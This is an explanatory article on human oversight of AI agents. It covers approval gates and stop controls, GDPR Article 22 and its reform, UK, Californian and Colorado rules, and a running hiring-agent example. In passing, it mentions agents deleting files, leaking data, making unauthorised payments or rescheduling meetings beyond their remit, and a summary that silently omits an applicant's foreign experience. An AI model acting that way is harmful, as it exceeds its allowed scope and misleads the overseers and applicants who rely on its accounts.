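# Human oversight of AI agents: what the law requires and what good practice adds

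## Human oversight and AI agents: the basic terms

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and tools to carry out a task over several steps. It can, for example, send email, edit records or make payments. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states require human oversight for certain uses of software, mainly where it helps make important decisions about people. Companies that run agents also supervise them for their own reasons, using approval prompts, spending limits and off switches that no statute requires.

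Hiring is a useful example because agents already do parts of it. Since October 2024, LinkedIn has offered agents that write job postings, draft messages to candidates and schedule interviews, according to the AI Agent Index's entry *LinkedIn Talent Agents*. According to SAP's marketing, its *Recruiting Assistant* contacts promising candidates and books interviews. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has described early agents that could also filter applicants, hold a first interview by chatbot and send feedback. In legal terms, LinkedIn and SAP are providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market. An employer that uses the system to hire is a deployer.

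Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post and has such an agent handle the whole process. The agent opens each application, writes a summary and updates the applicant's record. For each of the 40 people it invites to interview, it checks calendars, books a slot and sends an email. It sends the other 360 a rejection, which brings the total to 1,680 actions.

### Where a person can enter

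The employer could set the agent to prepare each rejection but send it only after a recruiter clicks to approve it. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, and the point at which the agent waits is an approval gate. Alternatively, the agent could send the rejections by itself while the recruiter watches a screen and steps in if something looks wrong. This is called a human on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

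While the recruiter is at lunch, a system with a human in the loop holds the rejections for approval, whereas a system with a human on the loop sends them out.

The lunch test also distinguishes arrangements that look alike on a screen. If the software holds every rejection email for an hour so that the recruiter can cancel it, the recruiter is on the loop, because the email goes out unless the recruiter acts. Baum and Laux find the same distinction between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, although the human's role has changed in kind.

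A person can also step in after a complaint. For example, an applicant writes that the agent misread a foreign degree, and the recruiter reopens the file and restores the application. This is an override, which means that a person reverses or replaces what the system decided or proposed. A recruiter who refuses a proposed rejection at an approval gate is also overriding the agent, but before the decision takes effect. Overriding a decision after a complaint corrects that one case, but the agent stays the same unless somebody looks for the cause. In the after-the-fact oversight that Baum and Laux describe, a person reads the logs every day or week and adjusts the system, which improves later decisions but doesn't change earlier ones.

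Finally, people can set limits before the agent starts. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* gives the example of an agent that may buy things up to a certain amount but must ask permission to spend more. The hiring agent might have no access to payroll records, or no power to reject anyone who has asked for a disability adjustment. A fixed limit is part of the system's design, and Baum and Laux count limits as human involvement only if people can revise them in response to what the system does.

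Limits also have a legal weakness. In the *Meaningful human involvement* section of its report on hiring tools, the ICO says that helping to configure a tool does not count as taking part in its decisions, because staff do this work long before any applicant appears.

None of this is much use if the agent makes the same mistake in every case. Suppose it misreads a date field and treats every applicant as lacking a work permit. The recruiter can override one rejection while the agent sends the next ten. The employer therefore also needs a stop control, which halts the whole system. The ICO's *Tech futures* report lists agents with no measures to monitor or stop their activity among its examples of poor implementation. Stopping the agent does not recall the emails it has already sent, so the recruiter still needs to override each of those rejections.

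Other writers use these terms differently, which matters when reading a vendor's claim or a statistic. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human in the loop" to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems with that label are really "AI in the loop", because a human decides and the software only advises. Other terms describe people who are less directly involved. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in command", a term from 2019 EU guidelines, for a person who keeps ultimate authority over the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall results.

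Baum and Laux make the more radical proposal that only a person on the loop can be an overseer, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has since adopted it. On this view, someone whose click the process needs is a component of the process, and someone who clicks "approve" without judgement is not overseeing anything. The point about judgement is hard to dispute, but the rest is awkward in practice, because a recruiter who reads each proposed rejection and refuses the bad ones protects applicants whether or not the theory counts that as oversight. Baum and Laux also allow that one person can be both component and overseer, and treat the resulting conflict as a design problem. An approval gate is therefore a form of human oversight in the ordinary sense, but its existence does not show that anyone used it properly.

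### How an agent differs from a scoring tool

The older laws on automated decisions date from when software was simpler. A scoring tool, for example, takes in data about a person and returns a number, a rank or a colour. In hiring, such tools rate CVs, predict how far a candidate will get, or assess skills from a game or a psychometric test. The overseer has one output to check, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the main question is whether it is correct.

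Even a single score can make it unclear whether a tool is advising a person or making the decision. In 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers it had identified as likely users of automated hiring tools. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making decisions by software alone, as it reports in *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making).

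One of its case studies shows how this happens. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but reads the green files and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, each red rejection is a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person in which no human took a meaningful part, even though the manager clicked the button. Meaningful human involvement requires someone who understands the output, weighs other evidence and has the authority to decide otherwise. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff cited by the ICO, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

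Agents make all this harder, most obviously because they take so many actions. If the recruiter spent 30 seconds on each of the 1,680 actions, the review would take 14 hours, and using the agent would save the employer little or no time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* slightly overstates the problem when it calls approval of every action in a long task "impossible by construction", since Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval of each action by default. But many people do not keep it up. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users had moved from in the loop to on the loop, where they interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against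 5% for new users.

A wrong score on a dashboard has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent with tools can send a mistaken email or wrongly change a record before anyone checks. Anyone reviewing the agent's work later therefore needs a log of its actions, because a list of its predictions is not enough.

Traditional software usually follows a fixed procedure, so its owner can list the steps and choose which ones need a person. An agent, as the ICO explains, can generate different ways of reaching the same goal. If the hiring agent is told to fill the interview slots, it might write to applicants or move a manager's other meetings. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand, and conclude that people have to judge an agent's conduct while it runs.

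The hardest difference for a lawyer is that an agent's work may contain no single moment that is plainly "the decision". For one of the 360 rejected applicants, the agent wrote a summary that left out two years of relevant work abroad, then marked the record "unsuitable". The rejection email, which looks like the decision, came after both steps. A recruiter who approves the email based on the summary is checking the agent's conclusion against the agent's own account of the facts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, raised this problem for decision-support software in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It noted that what the operator sees often reflects a series of analytical steps and decisions that the system has already made. Where operators rely heavily on such output, the EDPS recommends that deployers treat the system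 as if it were operating autonomously.

There is some evidence on how people and agents divide these smaller decisions, though it comes from programming. In an analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A similar split in hiring would be more troubling, because the employer would write "relevant experience required" and the agent would decide 400 times what counts as relevant.

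A human may therefore be in the loop for some of an agent's actions but not others, so an employer has to ask about each kind of action separately. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, the recruiter might be in the loop for rejections, on the loop for interview bookings, and not involved in the summaries.

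### Whom oversight protects

Legal requirements for human oversight mostly protect the people an AI system assesses. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, describes oversight as a safeguard against inappropriate machine judgements about them. These people rarely choose the system, and the EDPS observes that they may not even know about it.

Voluntary supervision mostly protects the company that operates the agent and the company's users and systems. The dangers of agents that Mitchell and colleagues list mostly threaten these same people and systems. For example, an agent may delete files without notice, leak sensitive data or make unauthorised payments.

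The same control can serve both purposes. If the hiring agent publishes the applicants' files, the applicants and the employer both suffer, and a stop control helps both. But the two purposes lead to different controls when the agent mistakenly rejects a good applicant. The applicant bears the loss, and the employer will probably never know about the mistake, whereas it would find out at the interview if the agent had invited an unsuitable candidate. A rejection email also costs nothing to send, so a spending limit will never catch it. An employer that designed its controls purely around its own losses would have little reason to put a gate before rejections.

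Lawmakers have used four mechanisms to supply that reason:

- Limits on decisions made without a person, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restrict when an organisation may leave to software a significant decision, one with legal or comparably serious effects on someone, such as on a job, loan or home.
- Review on request lets a person who has received an adverse outcome, meaning a significant decision that went against them, ask for a human to look at the case again.
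- A duty to make systems overseeable, as in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, obliges providers to build certain systems so that people can understand, correct and stop them.
- Decisions reserved to a person are those that a human must take, whatever the software recommends.

Most actions by most agents fall under none of the four. The best available data on what agents do comes from Anthropic, which sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents running on its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a looser test than the lunch test.

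The figures cover only one company's traffic around the turn of 2026, they rely on an AI model's classifications, and counting by tool call gives extra weight to long programming jobs. Anthropic also did not try to measure how many of the actions any law covers. Still, an agent that renames a variable, runs a test, orders stock or books a meeting room is not making a decision about a person.

The hiring agent is unusual in this respect. Its 360 rejections are adverse outcomes, and the 1,200 steps of reading, summarising and recording before the emails largely determine who is rejected. For the typical agent, the deployer chooses whether a person should look at an action. Either way, the deployer remains responsible for the result. The ICO stresses that organisations keep their data protection duties however much autonomy they give an agent.

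## The European and British limits on decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that an organisation leaves entirely to software. It has applied since May 2018 and is based on a similar article in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The UK kept the same text after leaving the EU, then replaced it with a more permissive version on 5 February 2026. An employer that uses the hiring agent in both Dublin and London must therefore follow different rules in each city when the agent rejects an applicant.

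Under both European and British law, the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In hiring, this is normally the employer, even if it bought the agent from someone else.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, even though its wording describes a person's right not to be subject to certain decisions, which sounds like something the person has to claim. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody objects. This matters for the 360 rejected applicants, most of whom will never find out how the employer rejected them. A breach can cost the employer up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

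The prohibition applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the 2023 case depended on what the word covers. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

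OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no action against SCHUFA, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-634/21. It had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is low.

The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court's main reason was that, if only the bank's refusal counted, the bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated and could not analyse, while the company that could explain it would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The Court did not want organisations to escape the rule by splitting one decision between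 two companies.

The judgment doesn't give a percentage for "strongly". "Almost all cases" was enough, and lower courts will have to decide how far below that the rule extends. A firm that rates CVs for many employers could fall within the rule if it is a controller for the ratings and those employers routinely reject everyone with a low rating. If the firm only processes data on an employer's instructions, the duty stays with the employer.

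Under SCHUFA, a step well before the final letter can count as the decision in law. The hiring agent's "unsuitable" mark is an obvious candidate.

### Human involvement that counts

Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a company might think it can easily avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. The Dutch courts' treatment of Uber's defence shows how judges may respond.

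On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown what qualified these employees to judge the cases or how much they had influenced the outcome. It considered their part little more than a symbolic act and therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions.

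The Ola case was about transparency and is not the source of the finding on symbolic involvement. Ola's drivers wanted to know how its software rated them. The court held that the company had to explain its use of a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which affected the work drivers received. The court was willing to apply the rules on automated decisions both to account closures and to this kind of profile, which affects someone's income a little at a time.

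Uber had built its own software. Hennis (2026) uses the case in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* to point out that Article 22 does not distinguish between developers and deployers. An employer can't answer an applicant's complaint by referring the applicant to the vendor.

In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities had already warned organisations against "fabricating" human involvement. Under these guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies what the software produces and has no actual influence on the result. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's ICO gives much the same advice in its guidance on AI and data protection.

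Applied to the recruiter with 360 proposed rejections, these tests are fairly demanding:

- **Authority.** The recruiter must be able to invite a rejected candidate to interview without having to justify it to someone who wants the post filled by Friday.
- **Competence.** The recruiter must know what the agent looked at before it marked someone "unsuitable", and what it tends to get wrong.
- **Relevant data.** The recruiter has to see the application as well as the agent's summary of it.
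- **Actual influence.** The recruiter's view must be able to change the result, and in some cases it should.

It is less clear how an employer would prove the last point. If the recruiter reverses none of the 360 rejections, the agent may have been right every time, or nobody may have really checked. Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a minimum number of reversals, and reviewers could meet a quota by reversing good decisions. But an employer whose recruiter approved all 360 rejections at ten seconds each would have trouble distinguishing its case from Uber's. The guidelines recommend that organisations record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates).

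### Which effects are serious enough

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's legal rights or status. The regulators' examples include cancelling a contract, refusing a housing benefit and denying entry to a country.

"Similarly significant" is vaguer. Under the guidelines, it depends on whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact is lasting, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. The preamble to the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". Preambles aren't binding, but the second example makes it hard for an employer to argue that a job rejection is too minor to count.

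Most of the hiring agent's other actions fall below this level when taken alone. Offering a candidate Tuesday instead of Wednesday is a choice about a person, but rarely a serious one. It could become serious if the agent offered only one slot and dropped anyone who couldn't make it, because the agent would then be rejecting candidates for their availability.

### The three exceptions

Even when all three conditions hold, Article 22 permits the decision in three situations.

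The first exception applies where the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Regulators read "necessary" strictly, and the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work as well. In an example from their guidelines that is close to the hiring agent, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications may find that it cannot draw up a shortlist without first removing the irrelevant ones automatically. The employer with 400 applications is in a weaker position, because a recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in about 33 hours.

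The second exception applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. More narrowly, section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant what the customer asked for. The legislature evidently saw less need for human involvement in those cases.

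The third is explicit consent. This works poorly in hiring, because European regulators doubt that someone who wants a job can freely refuse an employer's request. Consent is also valid only if people can refuse without being disadvantaged, so the employer would still need another process for those who refuse, presumably with a recruiter reading their applications.

In all three cases, the decision also may not be based on especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership, unless the person has given explicit consent to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. An agent that reads whole applications will often encounter such data, for example when a candidate mentions cancer treatment to explain a gap in employment or lists a union post.

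### The safeguards that remain

An employer that relies on contract or consent must still offer the applicant at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

Human intervention in this sense happens after the decision, for those who ask, whereas the meaningful human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22 has to happen before the decision in every case. The standard for the reviewer is similar, though. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the result, and should reassess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added.

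Applicants can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't know the reasons for it. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and the Court of Justice clarified what this requires on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the information included trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

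Telling a rejected job applicant "we use AI to match skills to the role" would fail this test. An explanation such as "the system counted three years of relevant experience, and the post required five" would come much closer to passing. If the agent's summary had left out the applicant's two years abroad, that explanation would also let them spot the mistake.

Regulators enforce these safeguards. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service there, €5 million. The inquiry began after a rider died in a road accident and the platform sent him an automatic message that it had deactivated his account. Among other breaches, the authority found that Foodinho had not properly let riders obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for automatically rejecting credit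 card applications and failing to give customers adequate reasons when they asked.

### The EU's unfinished reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several data laws. The proposal kept the three exceptions but replaced the ban with a permission for organisations to take significant decisions by software alone where one of the exceptions applied.

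This would make a difference in doubtful cases, though automated decisions would still be allowed on the same three grounds. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly, and the SCHUFA judgment depends partly on the view that Article 22 is a prohibition. A court that read the article as a conditional permission might be less willing to close gaps in it.

The proposal's second, more concrete change would have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. The employer with 400 applications would not have been denied the exception merely because a recruiter had a free week to review them.

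The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, resisted the first change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the second compromise kept a prohibition with limited exemptions, as several governments had demanded.

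The April compromise kept the second change in a weaker form, moving the point about contracts into recital 38, a paragraph of the preamble. Under this recital, a decision by software can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be taken another way. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate of 22 June, repeated this and added that a human's ability to take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it.

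A recital guides how judges read an article but cannot override it, and the article would still contain the word "necessary". Judges would therefore have to decide what "necessary" means once the fact that a human could make the decision no longer settles the question. The Commission's version of the recital includes one possible limit, which is that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. That would restrict which software the employer uses but would not require the employer to involve a recruiter.

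Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council's ambassadors examined a text on 7 October without adopting it and did not agree a mandate until 21 October. Public debate about the deal has mostly concerned subjects other than Article 22. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, highlights the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. The Council's position on Article 22 is now whatever the October mandate (document 14756/26) contains, and companies should not treat the April or June wording as final.

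The mandate is also not law. According to Rijo, the European Parliament had no position as of 25 October, its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and negotiations cannot begin until it has a position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament to settle its position. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, and on this timetable the data package will miss that date. In December 2026, an employer in the EU must still follow Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

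### The British alternative

The UK has already made the change the Council resisted, and gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone, without showing that one of the three old exceptions applies. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, and it must provide safeguards.

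Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into the statute what European regulators and courts had read into the word "solely". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The hiring agent's assessment of each applicant is clearly profiling, so a recruiter who relies on it heavily will find it harder to show that their own involvement was meaningful.

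Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old one for sensitive data. An organisation can base a solely automated significant decision on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires or permits the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. This is likely to affect employers more than they expect, because people include sensitive data in job applications. Article 22B also prohibits solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

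Article 22C sets out the safeguards. The organisation must:

- give people information about the significant decisions that it has taken about them by software alone;
- let them make representations;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest the decision.

Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement is meaningful and which effects are significant. Ministers could therefore change which decisions the limits cover without a new act of Parliament, although both Houses must approve the regulations.

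The difference in workload is large. Suppose one in twenty of the 360 rejected applicants asks for a human review. At five minutes a file, a London employer that follows Article 22C would spend 90 minutes on 18 reviews. A Dublin employer that could not use an exception would need a recruiter to consider all 360 applicants, which would take 30 hours. Even if each London review took four times as long, the total would be six hours.

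The other 342 British applicants get no human review, either because they accept the result or because they don't think a challenge is worth the effort. Some of them may have been rejected by mistake. The UK model works best for people who suspect an error and have the time and confidence to challenge the decision.

It also depends on employers recognising when their software is making the decision. An employer that believes its software only advises the recruiter will not send the notices that Article 22C requires, and its applicants will not know that they can ask for human intervention. The ICO's findings from contacting employers in 2025 suggest that this is common. If anything, the more permissive rule has made the definition of meaningful involvement more important.

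Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered that definition on 14 September 2026 in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick's summary of the committee's reasoning in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

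The committee's standard is stricter than it first appears. A recruiter who sees "unsuitable" before opening an application already knows the agent's opinion. To form an independent view, the recruiter might have to read the application before seeing the recommendation, but most software shows the recommendation first.

The report does not change the law, but a court or regulator applying Article 22A could find the committee's reasoning useful, since the statute leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The committee also called for an AI bill and a new regulator, and argued that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. The government had two months to respond but, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, made no commitments by the deadline.

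### Comparable rights elsewhere

Several other countries regulate the same kind of decision. Their rules mostly resemble Britain's in that the person affected has to act first. California and Colorado have their own tests.

China's Personal Information Protection Law has included such a right since 2021. South Korea added one to its Personal Information Protection Act in 2024, but people there cannot refuse a decision that rests on their consent, a law or a contract. Brazil's General Data Protection Law offers a review but does not require a human reviewer. The original 2018 text did, but Brazil removed that requirement before the law took full effect. Quebec's private-sector privacy act covers the widest range of automated decisions, because it applies even when their effects are not significant. It is also the only one of the four laws that requires organisations to tell each person about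 an automated decision without being asked.

| Statute | Trigger | Right | Who must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major impact on a person's rights and interests | An explanation, and refusal of a decision made only by automated means | The person |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests, including profiles for work or credit | A review, not necessarily by a human, and information about the criteria | The person |
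| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision; for refusal, one that significantly affects a person's rights or duties | Refusal, with the exceptions above, or an explanation; the organisation may have a human redo the decision | The person |
| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing | Notice, reasons, and a chance to put observations to an employee who can review the decision | Nobody for the notice; the person for the reasons |

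## Human review on request in California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22 of the GDPR, so people's rights against automated decisions depend on where they live. On 1 January 2027, Colorado's new statute takes effect and California's regulations start to bind businesses that already use automated decision software. Both laws cover hiring and can require an employer to have a person review a rejection. They differ most in how they treat an employer whose recruiter already reads every file.

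### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations under the state's consumer privacy act apply to automated decision-making technology, software that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Software substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

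"Human involvement" has its own definition, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, breaks into three parts. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it;
- analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

A business has to meet all three parts. A recruiter who sees the hiring agent's "unsuitable" mark but never opens the application fails the second. A junior recruiter who can approve rejections but needs a manager's permission to reverse one probably fails the third.

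European regulators ask for much the same things, but they also want evidence that the reviewer has some influence on results. The Californian definition does not require this, and it sets no minimum time per file. A recruiter who analyses all 360 proposed rejections and agrees with every one therefore meets the definition, though, as in Europe, it would be difficult to prove that the analysis took place.

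The agency's first proposal, in November 2024, covered much more, including software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. Under that wording, the rules would have applied to an employer even if a recruiter had read every file. The agency dropped the category in May 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes the changed definitions to public comments and further consideration. The agency also deleted a passage on evaluating the need for human involvement from its separate rules on risk assessments. Its board adopted the final text on 24 July 2025.

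### Opting out, appealing and the exception for hiring

The regulations apply to decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Work includes independent contracting, so the regulations could cover a ride-hailing driver in Los Angeles who is not an employee.

Many small employers are outside the rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A company with 400 applicants and $10 million in revenue would probably meet none of these conditions.

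A covered business must tell people about the software before or when it collects the information it plans to use. The notice must explain how the software works, what part a human plays and what will happen to anyone who opts out. A person who opts out is entitled to a decision by another process, which for a job applicant would presumably mean a recruiter reading the application.

The business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider what the person submits, and have the authority to overturn the decision. Most employers will probably find the appeal easier to staff, because the agent handles everyone first and recruiters see only the people who object. An opt-out requires the employer to run a second process alongside the agent for an unknown number of applicants.

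Employers may not have to offer either, because a further exception applies when a business uses the software solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Under these regulations, an employer that meets these conditions can let software reject an applicant without giving the applicant any way to request human review.

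The conditions are harder for an agent to meet than they look. If the hiring agent also drops people who can't make its interview slots, it no longer assesses only their ability to do the job. If it routinely leaves foreign employment out of its summaries, the employer would struggle to show that the agent works, and might also face a claim of national-origin discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on the exception therefore needs to test the agent beforehand and keep testing it as the vendor changes it.

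Applicants who cannot appeal because of the exception still have a right of access. They can ask what the business used the software for, how the software processed their information, what output it produced and how that output affected the decision.

### Colorado's four steps

Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024, postponed it, and then replaced it before its main duties took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. As Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains, the legislature removed the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining duties are mainly to inform people and to review decisions when they ask.

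The new act has no revenue threshold and applies to non-profit organisations. It covers the same fields as California's regulations and adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits. It applies where an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

An employer must take four steps. The first is to give notice that it uses the software. A prominent notice on the page where people apply is enough.

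Second, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how to find out more about the tool and the data, and how to use the rights that follow. The employer must send this explanation even if nobody asks for it, so if the agent influenced all 360 rejections, it must send 360 explanations. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft the attorney general proposed on 11 August, gives a similar example in which software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview and the employer has to notify the other 77. If the employer already sends them notices under federal credit-reporting law, it can add the Colorado information to those.

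Third, the person can ask for the personal data behind the decision and correct factual mistakes in it, but can't correct opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a job applicant can correct "three years of experience" to "five years of experience", but can't demand that the employer change "unsuitable" to "suitable".

The fourth step is meaningful human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), defined this as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who also:

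- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training for the task;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The August draft, which the department wrote after the act passed, relies on the same subsection of the statute for the evidence, the training and the authority. Its definition goes further than California's by referring to "primary evidence". For a job application, that presumably means the application itself, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would not meet the definition.

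### What the attorney general's rules add

The attorney general revised the August proposal in October, held a hearing on 26 October and adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). Staney, who writes about recruitment, adds that the rules were not yet final on 3 December. They are due to take effect with the act.

Under the adopted rules, the employer has 10 days to confirm that it has received a request and 45 days to finish the review. The rules also provide that AI "may not assist" in the review, so the recruiter can't ask the hiring agent, or presumably any similar tool, to reread the file and suggest an answer.

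The August proposal included much more detail about the reviewer, although the department may have changed the wording since. Where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer should know the subject well enough for the stakes, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior management. The reviewer must give reasons that relate to the evidence in the case, and a general account of how the software works is not enough. The employer must keep a record of who reviewed the decision, when, what they saw and why they decided as they did.

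The proposal was less demanding about how much the reviewer must examine. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may check it, correct it and run the decision again. If it lacked important information, the reviewer should consider the new evidence. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card because their credit score is too low. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and ends the review. This seems inconsistent with a definition that requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, and an employer could try the same reasoning to dismiss an applicant's complaint after a quick technical check.

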